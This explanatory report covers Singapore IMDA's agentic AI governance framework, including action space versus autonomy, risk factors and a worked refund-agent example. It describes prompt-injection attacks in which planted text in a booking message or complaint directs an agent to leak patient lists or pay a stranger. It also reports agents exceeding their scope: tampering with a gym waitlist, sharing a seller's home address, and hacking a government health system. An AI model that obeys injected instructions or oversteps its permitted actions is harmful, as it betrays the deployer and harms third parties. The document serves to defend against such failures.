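# Limiting AI agents' autonomy and tool access under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

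## The framework and the agents it covers

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a voluntary guide for organisations that want to use AI agents. An agent here means software, built on a language model, that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal a user sets. An ordinary chatbot only produces text, but an agent can also look up a customer's record, change a booking or make a payment, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation.

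The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a Singapore government agency. IMDA (2026) says it regulates through licences and codes of practice and also promotes the country's digital economy. The guide reflects both roles. Most of it concerns what can go wrong with agents, but IMDA also says it hopes that organisations which manage the risks will adopt agents "with greater confidence".

### Audience, legal status and versions

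IMDA wrote the advice for deployers, meaning organisations that use an agent, whether they built it or bought it. Companies that train the underlying models are not the main audience, though the roles can overlap. For example, a bank that writes and runs its own agent is both provider and deployer. The government has been slightly inconsistent about the audience. In a parliamentary reply of 5 August 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) described the framework as guidance for "developers of agentic AI systems".

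The framework has no legal force of its own, but existing law still applies. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act among the statutes that already cover many AI risks, alongside guidelines for healthcare, finance and legal services. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) added the Online Criminal Harms Act, which the police can use against AI-enabled scams. The ministry also said that employers who use AI tools must still meet the fair-hiring requirements of the Workplace Fairness Act, which it described as "upcoming". A company whose agent leaks customers' addresses may therefore have to answer for the leak under data-protection law, whether or not it followed IMDA's advice.

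Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, announced version 1.0 on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MDDI's official statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the first of its kind and as an extension of a general AI governance framework from 2020. In The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), Teo called it "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", but thought it better to state some expectations while companies were still designing their agents.

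Version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June. It appears to be the current version. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, which an IMDA subsidiary maintains, dates the last update to May 2026. On 14 October, IMDA launched a kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) described the kit as building on the January framework and mentioned no newer edition.

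The May revision left the outline of the advice on assessing and limiting risk alone. IMDA's version 1.0 already had the same two steps, which are to choose a suitable use case and then to bound the risk by design. What changed is mostly detail:

- IMDA added two factors that make failure more likely, which the law firm Baker McKenzie also picks out in its summary of the changes. One is the use of an agent that an outside party provides or operates, because the deployer may see and control less of it. The other is the complexity of the system as a whole.
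- Three companies contributed accounts of how they limit their own agents: Dayos, which automates IT and other business processes, the drug maker MSD, and the Singapore bank OCBC.
- IMDA included a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that ships with permissive settings.

A related addition later in the document is an overview of the types of control a deployer can choose from. It distinguishes rules that software enforces from rules that appear only in the agent's prompt.

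### The four parts

IMDA divides its advice into four parts, which it calls dimensions.

1. *Assess and bound the risks upfront*: the deployer decides whether a task suits an agent at all, and then limits what the agent can reach and do.
2. *Make humans meaningfully accountable*: the deployer divides responsibility among its own teams and its suppliers, and chooses the points at which a person must approve an action.
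3. *Implement technical controls and processes*: technical teams build in safeguards, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards.
4. *Enable end-user responsibility*: the deployer tells users what the agent can do and which data it can see, and trains staff to supervise it without losing their own skills.

The first part of the framework applies at the planning stage, before a project gets what IMDA calls the "green light". Choices made then determine how much work the other three parts require. If an agent has no means of making payments, nobody has to design an approval step for payments or test whether the agent pays the right people. The deployer weighs the use case, limits the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact, gives it an identity and permissions, and then judges whether the residual risk is tolerable. IMDA acknowledges that some risk always remains.

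The parts overlap somewhat. Human approval belongs to the second part, but the amount of human involvement also helps determine an agent's autonomy, which IMDA tells deployers to limit in the first part. IMDA also recommends software-enforced limits in the first part but explains them in the third. It asks deployers to treat the parts as a loop, reassessing the risk if monitoring reveals an anomaly and tightening the limits if necessary.

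### What an agent consists of

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and that software agents running on fixed rules are much older than language models. Its framework covers only agents built on generative models and lists eight components of such agents. A dental clinic's agent that handles requests to move appointments can illustrate them. A patient might write that Tuesday is impossible and ask for a morning next week.

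The *model* is the language model that interprets the message and works out what to do. The *instructions* are standing text in which the clinic sets out, in ordinary language, the agent's role and constraints: move appointments, be polite, give no medical advice. *Memory* is stored information the model can use, such as a note that this patient has previously asked for morning appointments. A plain chatbot may also have all three.

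*Planning and reasoning* is the model's ability to break the request into steps. Here the steps would be to find the booking, list the free mornings, offer two of them, move the appointment and send a confirmation. *Tools* are the functions the agent calls to carry out those steps. One tool reads the calendar, another changes it, and a third sends text messages. One agent can also serve as a tool for another, as when a supervising agent passes billing questions to a specialist. *Protocols* are common standards for connecting agents to other software, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and data sources and the Agent2Agent Protocol for other agents. If the clinic's calendar software supports MCP, nobody has to write a special connection for it.

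The last two components are new in version 1.5. *Controls* limit what the agent can do and how freely it can act. IMDA names three types as most relevant: access controls, guardrails and human approvals. In the clinic, an access control keeps the agent out of the dental records, a guardrail checks outgoing messages for other patients' details, and the agent needs a receptionist's approval to cancel an operation. *Logging and monitoring* records what the agent did at each step, so the clinic can find out why a patient came at the wrong time.

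IMDA's January list had only six components. The diagram now shows controls and logs alongside the model and its tools, a small editorial change that is useful to a deployer reading a vendor's product description. IMDA says an agent "usually" has these parts, so a buyer can ask where they are.

### How an agent goes wrong

IMDA considers most of the risks familiar. Agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models, including the tendency to make things up, but these weaknesses can show up in new ways in each component. A model may produce a plan that does not match what the user meant, call the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. A badly chosen MCP server may contain code that copies the user's data to someone else.

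In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, which can turn the agent's own tools against the deployer. The method works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. For example, an attacker could send the clinic a message that looks like a booking request but also contains an instruction to text tomorrow's full patient list to a certain number. A chatbot without tools could only write a bad reply, but the clinic's agent could send the list because it has access to the calendar and a messaging tool.

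IMDA says exposure to outside content raises the likelihood of failure, and contrasts an agent that browses the open web with one that reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff. The clinic cannot choose the safer arrangement, because the agent's whole job is to read messages from strangers, but it can decide what the agent is able to do after reading them. If the calendar tool returns only free slots and the sender's own booking, the agent has no patient list to reveal, even if it follows the planted instruction. Much of the case for limiting tools and data rests on examples like this one, where the deployer cannot keep bad input out but can make it fairly harmless.

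### The five kinds of harm

Both versions of the framework name the same five harmful outcomes.

- *Erroneous actions* are plain mistakes, such as an appointment on the wrong date or flawed code. How bad they are depends on the setting: a wrong date for a medical appointment can affect someone's health.
- *Unauthorised actions* fall outside the agent's permitted scope, for instance when it skips a human approval that company policy requires.
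- *Biased or unfair actions* treat groups of people differently without good reason. IMDA's examples are choosing suppliers, paying out grants and hiring.
- *Data breaches* expose or alter sensitive data, either because an attacker exploited the agent or because the agent failed to recognise the data as sensitive.
- *Disruption of connected systems* covers damage to whatever the agent is plugged into. It might delete a live codebase or swamp another service with requests.

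Some real incidents are hard to classify under this list. Chee describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. IMDA defines an unauthorised action relative to a scope that somebody has set, and a person who asks for a place in a gym class has probably not thought to rule out tampering with the waitlist. The agent's action may therefore not meet IMDA's definition, even though most people would call it unauthorised. In another case Chee describes, Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge. That is a data breach and, quite possibly, an unauthorised action too. Both incidents harmed someone other than the agent's user.

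Version 1.5 also has a separate section on harms that grow with speed and scale, which version 1.0 covered in two short examples. If an agent invents an inventory figure at one step, later steps can order far too much or too little. Agents with different goals can work against each other, as when a customer-service agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the refunds. Pricing agents at rival firms might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. IMDA says researchers are still studying how far such systems create new kinds of risk rather than more of the existing kinds.

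### The government's position in late 2026

Singapore's Parliament took up the question of regulation in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health system. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*, called it the first known case of AI hacking a government network. OpenAI discovered the June intrusion in August and alerted the Australian authorities only weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026), and at least three Singapore MPs filed questions.

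Teo replied in writing on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. Teo added that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day, Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State in the same ministry, told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to adapt them to more autonomous systems.

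MDDI had given almost the same answer on 14 October 2025. It had used the same phrase, "extensions of existing challenges", for the risks of agents and had also promised a review. IMDA published two versions of the framework in the year between the two answers, but the government's account of the law hardly changed.

On 6 May, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry named no trigger in its reply (MDDI, 2026). When Cai Yinzhou, another MP, asked about mandatory requirements in August, MDDI pointed to its July reply, where it had said that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work.

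The Australian case also doesn't fit IMDA's framework well, because the framework covers how an organisation limits its own agents and can do little about agents released by others. Tan Kiat How's answer to that problem was ordinary cyber defence, with responsibility falling on Singapore's organisations, especially those that run critical infrastructure. In the same sitting, Tan raised an incident closer to the framework's subject. An employee at the food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses.

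By November the discussion had shifted towards identity. The MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check who it belongs to and what it may do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that Jasmin Lau, another Senior Minister of State in the ministry, supported the aim but did not commit to the registry. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry to track public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. As industry standards develop, the government will assess whether the country needs a national registry.

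## Action space and autonomy as two separate measures

IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action space* from its *autonomy*. The action space is the range of actions the agent can take, including transactions. The agent's tools and its permissions on them determine that range. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, for example by working out the steps itself, and it depends on the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement.

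The dental clinic's agent has a larger action space if it has a tool for cancelling appointments, and more autonomy if it may decide on its own that a vague message about Tuesday amounts to a cancellation.

### Where the terms come from

IMDA credits the distinction to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper written with the consultancy Capgemini. The Forum profiles agents on seven dimensions: function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. IMDA uses two of these, autonomy and authority, and renames authority "action-space", keeping "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative labels.

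On the Forum's scale, authority runs from read-only access to full administrative control. The Forum gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy because it finds its own way around the rooms it has mapped, but low authority because it can only sense, move and vacuum. *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) contrasts the vacuum with a personal digital assistant that can access sensitive data on several platforms and act on its user's behalf. The Forum treats authority and autonomy as design choices, not inherent properties of a system, so a deployer who buys a capable agent can still decide how much of each to give it.

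IMDA defines autonomy slightly more narrowly than the Forum does. The Forum includes an agent's ability to define objectives, whereas IMDA takes the goal as given and considers how freely the agent pursues it. IMDA's January version followed the Forum in describing an agent that decides "when and how to act", but the May version dropped "when" without explanation. That word matters for an agent that starts work unprompted, such as one that watches an inbox overnight. In its case study for the May version, the bank OCBC still lists "no self-initiation of actions" among its limits on autonomy.

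### The parts of an action space

IMDA breaks down action space by which systems an agent can access and what it can do in them. Some tools work only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code or analyse data without affecting other systems. Others give the agent access to the organisation's internal systems, such as its databases, or to external services. Within each system, the agent may be able only to read information, or also to change it (write access).

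The clinic's agent reads from and writes to an internal calendar, and it sends texts through an external service. This first description is useful but coarse, since a calendar tool that returns only free slots and one that returns every patient's name both count as reading from an internal system. A deployer has to check the permissions to tell them apart.

### The parts of autonomy

An agent's instructions can hold it to a detailed standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed sequence of steps that leaves it few decisions, or tell it to use its own judgment. For human involvement, IMDA lists four levels:

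- *Agent proposes, human operates*: a person reviews and approves every action.
- *Agent and human collaborate*: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over or pause the work at any time.
- *Agent operates, human approves*: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
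- *Agent operates, human observes*: the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA does not explain how to combine instructions and human involvement into one judgment of autonomy. If one version of the clinic's agent follows an SOP exactly all night with nobody watching, and another makes its own plans but needs a receptionist to approve every step, it is hard to say which has more autonomy.

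IMDA combined ideas from its two main sources in one definition, but those sources would probably lead to different answers about the night-time agent. The World Economic Forum distinguishes autonomy, which involves choosing what to do, from automation, which means reliably doing what the system was programmed to do without human intervention. On that view, the night-time agent is mostly automated. The source for the four levels is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may have high autonomy if it runs constantly in the background without supervision.

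### Five levels reduced to four

Feng and colleagues have five levels, which they name after the role of the user.

| Level in the essay | What the user does | Nearest IMDA level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Agent proposes, human operates |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate |
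| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may have no way to take over directly | Agent and human collaborate, in part |
| 4. Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck | Agent operates, human approves |
| 5. Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Agent operates, human observes |

IMDA seems to have merged the collaborator and consultant roles in its "collaborate" level, where the person can take over the work, as a collaborator can, or pause the agent and request a change, as a consultant can. Consultation mostly disappears as a separate kind of involvement. In the essay's example, an agent writing a research report may ask a user in the consultant role what the report needs to achieve, whereas with an approver it picks a format and asks for confirmation. IMDA sorts its levels mainly by how often the agent needs approval,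 so an open question to the user has no obvious place in them, although IMDA suggests elsewhere that agents ask for clarification before proceeding.

IMDA also changed both ends of the scale. At the bottom, the essay's operator does the long-term planning. IMDA's January text was close to this, with a human who "directs and approves" every step, but in the May text the human "reviews and approves" every action. An agent could now plan an entire project and still be at the bottom level, as long as a person approves each action. At the top, the essay's observer can change what the agent does only by shutting it down. IMDA requires only that the agent can act without approval, so a person could still step in. The essay also allows the "user" to be another AI agent, while IMDA's levels concern only humans.

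Feng and colleagues say that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, by which they mean how well an agent performs on benchmarks. (IMDA, confusingly, uses "capabilities" as another name for action space.) A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They illustrate this with an agent whose model, computer environment and four tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing) stay fixed. They describe how it would respond at each of the five levels of autonomy to the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

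*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly varied the autonomy of an agent that wrote messages for participants. One version always needed the participant's approval before sending, another sent everything automatically, and a third asked for approval only when it detected potentially sensitive information. All three could write and send messages, and they differed only in when the participant had to approve.

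### IMDA's software engineering example

The May version added a two-by-two illustration, using an agent that helps with software engineering.

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read a specific file. Cannot write to files or use the web. | Can browse the web and read and modify files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed SOP, or both. |
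| More autonomy | Can search and read any file to diagnose problems. Cannot write to files or access external systems. | Can browse the web, write code, run tests, and deploy features and fixes independently. |

An action that needs approval still belongs to the action space. The definitions leave this open, but IMDA's example places the agent that needs approval at every step on the side with the "larger" action space. Requiring approval lowers autonomy, and only blocking an action outright shrinks the action space.

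A deployer may still set both measures in one menu. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, controls external tools with "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. Changing a rule from "allow" to "ask" reduces the agent's autonomy, while changing it to "deny" removes the tool from its action space.

### Hard cases

An agent whose only tool makes payments has the shortest possible tool list, but its action space could be enormous. A tool that pays any amount to any account counts as one tool, and so does a tool that pays up to $200 to twelve approved suppliers. IMDA's May definition captures this difference better than the January one because it adds the permissions on each tool. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, runs a payroll agent along these lines. Before each monthly run, its human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can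 access and the most it can transfer in total. The credential shrinks the action space without removing a tool. However, action space measures only breadth. One wrong payment can be serious even if the agent had few payments to choose from, so IMDA considers severity separately when it assesses risk.

IMDA puts its read-only engineering agent on the "smaller" side of action space. That is fair if the worry is damaged files, but less convincing if the worry is a leak. An agent that can read every file has access to any file an attacker might want, and its answers to users alone may leak some of the contents. IMDA's agent at least has no access to external systems. An agent that only reads ten databases does not have a clearly larger or smaller action space than one that reads and writes to a single database. A deployer would do better to record read and write access separately than to combine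 them on one scale.

A shell tool runs typed commands on a computer. It may appear as one entry in a list of tools, but its commands can read, edit and delete files, install programs and contact other machines. CodeBuddy treats reading, editing, shell commands and web requests as separate categories, although a shell command can also read files, edit them and make web requests.

Even a single command can be hard to classify. In one of Tencent's examples, the agent proposes to back up a database and tells the user that the operation is read-only. The command does only read the original database, but it also writes a compressed copy of all the data to a backup folder. If an agent has a shell, its tool list shows very little of what it can do. The rights of the account that runs the commands, and the files and networks that account can reach, describe the action space much better.

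A **computer-use agent**'s main tools are a computer and browser, which it operates by scrolling, clicking and typing as a person would. IMDA says such an agent can take any action a human can take with them, without specially defined tools. Reading and writing are also harder to separate, because the same click can open a page or place an order. The accounts the browser is signed in to and the sites it can visit mostly determine what the agent can do, as a tool list does for other agents.

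Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested computer-use agents for possible public-sector work. One task was to test the safety of other organisations' chatbots, and the testers included a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. In some instances the agent followed them and went to arbitrary web addresses, which required only a browser. A list of permitted websites, which IMDA mentions as one possible remedy, would reduce the agent's action space without removing the browser.

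In its account of these tests, IMDA adds that computer-use agents tend to have both a broader action space and more autonomy. The broader action space follows almost from the definition of a computer-use agent, but greater autonomy is only a tendency. Feng and colleagues describe the same computer-use agent at all five levels of autonomy, and they class OpenAI's Operator, a commercial computer-use agent, at level 2.

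If a person must approve every step but clicks "yes" without reading, the agent is formally at IMDA's lowest autonomy level. In practice it is close to the highest level, and perhaps beyond it, since the observer at that level might read the logs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same point about its own levels, that an agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration indicates when approvals are only a formality.

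IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Low rejection rates and quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping, but a very reliable agent would also produce few rejections. *Agent Reliability Profiles* describes a more direct test, in which evaluators insert harmless but materially wrong proposals into the queue, block them from taking effect, and see whether the reviewers notice. A reviewer who approves several of these proposals is providing little oversight.

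Autonomy can also increase gradually when reviewers do their job. By default, CodeBuddy saves a user's approval of a shell command permanently for that project or command, so the user has less to approve over time. Tencent limits this effect by requiring approval again if a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has already whitelisted it.

### Are the two measures independent?

A deployer can change an agent's action space or its autonomy without changing the other. Feng and colleagues vary an agent's autonomy while holding its tools constant, and IMDA assumes in its two-by-two grid that all four combinations are possible.

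A larger action space gives an agent more to decide, even if its instructions and approval rules stay the same. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of five steps can follow 243 different sequences. If someone adds seven tools, giving it ten actions to choose from at each step, it can follow 100,000. An agent with only one possible action, and no options within it, has almost nothing to decide, however freely its instructions are worded.

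Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. Their example is a tool that can manipulate a database, which creates new situations in which the agent may need to seek approval. A deployer can apply the same rule without a certificate by reviewing an agent's autonomy whenever its tools change.

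Some companies combine the two measures. The drug maker MSD, for example, sorts its agents into five levels of "agency" based on permissions, human oversight, the scope of data and other factors. A single scale is probably easier to run in a company with 75,000 employees. But two agents can be placed on the same level for different reasons, one because it has access to too much and the other because nobody checks it, and those problems need different remedies.

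### Attempts at measurement

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure how well an agent completes tasks and provide little information about how often a deployer requires it to stop and ask.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein, Bansal and colleagues (2025) score an agent by inspecting its code, without running it. They look for features related to its impact and to human oversight, and apply the method to applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents. Impact seems closer to what IMDA calls action space than to what it calls autonomy, so their score covers some of both. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection cheap and safe enough for a preliminary check, but object that it misses how users and agents interact. For example, an inspector may find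 an approval step in the code but can't tell from it whether anyone reads the requests.

Sources also use these terms differently. Cihon and colleagues compare several existing scales, including one from the software company LangChain that they label "action space". At its lower levels, humans specify which action the system takes. At higher levels, the model chooses the steps and actions from a set that humans have fixed. The scale therefore measures who decides, which IMDA would call autonomy.

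Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The evaluator sets a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches the threshold, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives it approvals and rejections in the next round, as at level 4, and becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. Rating an agent at level 1 would take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects.

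The procedure is a sketch, and it is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument. If an evaluator swaps in a better model and leaves the approval rules unchanged, the agent will probably need less help and get a higher rating, even though its designers have given it no more freedom. The procedure measures how much autonomy an agent could manage, which is useful to know before granting autonomy, but a deployer also needs to know how much the agent has.

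*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* offers measures that address that question more directly for agents already in use. If an agent acts alone until something triggers a handover, evaluators check whether it hands over at the right moments, how long a person takes to respond and gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. These delays matter because a right to intervene that exists on paper is of little use if the agent finishes the job before anyone can exercise it.

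Action space is easier to measure when every tool is narrow, because a deployer can list the tools, the inputs they accept and the systems they access. No such list is complete for a shell or a browser. A practical alternative, suggested by IMDA's advice on the personal assistant OpenClaw, is to attempt forbidden actions before deployment and see whether the restrictions hold. A successful attempt proves that the agent can take the action, but a failed one rules out only the route the tester tried.

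## Assessing an agent's risk before deployment

IMDA wants deployers to identify what could go wrong with a proposed use of an agent, and weigh that against the benefit, before they commit to it. Risk is a function of *likelihood*, the probability that something goes wrong, and *impact*, how severe the result would be. IMDA doesn't specify the function, so a deployer could multiply scores for the two, place each risk on a grid or write out a judgment.

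IMDA says that deterministic workflows, meaning software that follows fixed rules, may serve some uses better than an agent. If a shop refunds every unopened item returned within 30 days, ordinary software can apply that rule the same way every time. A language model is more useful for requests that nobody can list in advance, such as a request to keep a lamp that arrived scratched in exchange for a discount. The shop can also use both. According to IMDA, most agents in businesses already combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

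IMDA lists ten factors for judging risk but gives no similar list for benefits. Its case studies mostly mention savings of time and money. For example, the Singapore company Cyber Sierra built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. At a Hong Kong financial institution, the agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. A deployer would still have to subtract the time people spend checking the answers from that saving. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes staff made when they did the work themselves.

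### The ten factors

Five of the factors affect impact and five affect likelihood. IMDA says the list is not exhaustive.

| Factor | What the deployer asks | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | | |
| Domain and use case | How much error can the setting tolerate? How many critical processes rely on the agent? | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
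| Sensitive data | Can the agent see personal or confidential data, and keep it between sessions? | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Can it send data or requests outside the organisation? | Sandboxed or internal tools | Other companies' services |
| Scope of actions | Can it change data or only read it? Does it have few possible actions or many? | A few predefined tools | Control of a whole computer |
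| Reversibility | How easily can someone undo its changes? | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| **Likelihood** | | | |
| Autonomy | Does it follow a set procedure or choose its own steps? | Following an SOP | Using its best judgment at every step |
| Task complexity | How many steps are there, and how much analysis does each need? | Listing the action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
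| Exposure to external systems | What outside content does it take in, and who maintains the source? | An internal knowledge base | The open web |
| Outside provider | How much of the agent can the deployer see and control? | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | How many agents interact, and do they feed back into each other? | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand work over |

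External access appears in the lists for both impact and likelihood. An agent that sends data to another company's service can leak that data or disrupt the service with too many requests, which increases the potential impact. Data coming in from outside can contain prompt injections, which make failure more likely. Web browsing usually increases both, because even an agent that only reads pages can leak a customer's name by including it in the address of a page it requests.

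A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fail at about 3% of three-step tasks and 18% of twenty-step tasks. Real errors aren't independent, because an early mistake can mislead the agent later on, or the agent may correct it at a later step, so actual failure rates may differ.

The autonomy factor covers only the agent's instructions, so a deployer who adds human approval has to remember to count it. None of the listed factors directly covers how much damage a single action can do, such as the largest payment a tool can make.

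### A refund agent, assessed twice

Suppose an online homeware shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. It receives about 100 requests a day, and the average refund is $40. The shop and all its figures are invented.

In the first design, the shop buys an agent from a vendor and tells it to resolve complaints fairly. The agent reads customers' messages and photos, searches and edits the whole customer database, browses the web to check deliveries, and writes its own emails. It keeps a memory of past cases, and its refund tool can pay any amount to any account.

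The shop then narrows the agent's access but keeps the same vendor, model and instructions. The agent can now read only the signed-in customer's orders, and it has no web browser, email tool or memory between sessions. It replies in the chat window and checks deliveries through a fixed lookup with the courier. The refund tool offers a full refund or a 20% discount. The order system calculates the amount, and the money can go only to the original payment card. Software blocks any refund above $100 and stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000, leaving staff to handle the rest.

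| Factor | First design | After narrowing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Customers' money | Customers' money | None |
| Sensitive data | Every customer's record, plus memory | One customer's orders, no memory | Large fall |
| Access to external systems | Payment provider, email, web | Payment provider, courier lookup | Fall |
| Scope of actions | Edit any record, pay anyone any amount | Read orders, make two kinds of capped refund | Large fall |
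| Reversibility | Money sent to a stranger is hard to recover | A refund to a customer is also hard to recover | Little |
| Autonomy | Own judgment | Own judgment | None |
| Task complexity | Interpret the complaint and apply the returns policy | Mostly the same | Little |
| Exposure to external systems | Messages, photos, web pages | Messages, photos, courier data | Some fall |
| Outside provider | Vendor's agent | Vendor's agent | None |
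| System complexity | One agent | One agent | None |

The new design mostly reduces the impact of errors rather than their likelihood. The agent now reads less outside content, but it still has to decide whether a lamp is really scratched, and it will probably misjudge about as many complaints as before. If it wrongly grants 2% of requests, the shop loses about $80 a day in either design.

The worst case differs much more between the two designs. In the first, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent empty the account it pays from and email the customer database to a stranger. In the second, the software limits the loss to $5,000 a day, and the agent can't look up other customers' records. To reduce everyday errors, the shop would have to change something other than access, such as giving the agent a standard operating procedure for damaged goods or having a person review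 doubtful cases.

The reversibility row hardly changes because a smaller refund is no easier to get back. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval.

If the shop later adds a second agent to block large refunds, as in IMDA's example of conflicting agents, the system will become more complex. The refund agent's access would stay the same, but a new assessment would have to cover how the two agents behave together.

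### Threat modelling and taint tracing

The ten factors describe a use case in general terms. *Threat modelling* makes the assessment more specific by working out, step by step, how an attacker might compromise the system. IMDA names three common threats to agents: tool misuse, the compromise of the agent's privileges, and memory poisoning, in which false or malicious information enters the agent's stored memory.

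For the refund agent, one such sequence starts when a customer buys a cheap candle and complains about it. The complaint includes a line that looks like a note from the shop's management approving a $4,000 payment to a specified bank account. The agent treats the line as an instruction and calls the refund tool, and the customer withdraws the money. The shop can then check what would stop the attack at each step. Nothing would stop it in the first design unless the model detected the trick, while in the second it would fail at the refund tool, which has no field for a bank account.

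IMDA recommends *taint tracing* for complex systems. The deployer maps the agent's workflows and tracks how untrusted data can move through them. The shop would start by marking everything an outsider can submit, such as chat messages, photos and the delivery note a customer typed when placing the order. The note remains untrusted even in the shop's own database because a customer wrote it.

Next, the shop traces where the marked data can go. Once the model reads the message, an attacker may influence anything it writes, including the inputs it gives to tools. In the first design, the marked data can affect the amount and account number of a payment, the recipient of an email, and the agent's memory, through which it can reach the next customer's case. In the second design, it can affect the wording of the reply and the choice between a refund, a discount and a refusal. An attacker can still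 get an undeserved refund, but the money can go only to the card used to pay for the order.

IMDA refers deployers to draft instructions from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). CSA published the final version, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), on 17 June, twelve days after the framework's latest update. The final version covers mapping workflows to find points an attacker could exploit, and works through examples such as coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. In comments on the draft, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the addition of taint tracing but asked for more guidance on it.

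### Judging the residual risk

After setting limits, the deployer decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA asks organisations to make this judgment but gives no test for it. The homeware shop must decide whether the time saved is worth about $80 a day in mistakes, a worst-case loss of $5,000 in a day and a small chance of exposing a customer's order history. If it isn't, the shop can restrict the agent further, add human approval or decide not to deploy it.

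A vendor's agent is harder to judge because the deployer may not know what the agent logs or how it stores data. IMDA advises deployers to ask vendors for technical controls such as records of each tool call. If the vendor can't provide them, the deployer should consider another product or a narrower use, such as one without sensitive data.

IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses of agents, but it doesn't say who should accept the residual risk. For an agent that drafts parts of internal reports, PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" who confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, while a separate technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The team gives the owner, who presumably wants the project to go ahead, a second opinion.

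The refund agent's customers also bear some of the risk, but nobody asks them whether they accept it. IMDA leaves that decision to the organisation, so a deployer has to deliberately count harm to other people. Otherwise the shop might treat a leaked address as minor because the leak does the shop little harm.

### GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a more structured method, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech and Lee at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They consider threat modelling, including taint tracing, highly complex for developers without security training. The ARC Framework instead provides a register of known risks and the controls for each.

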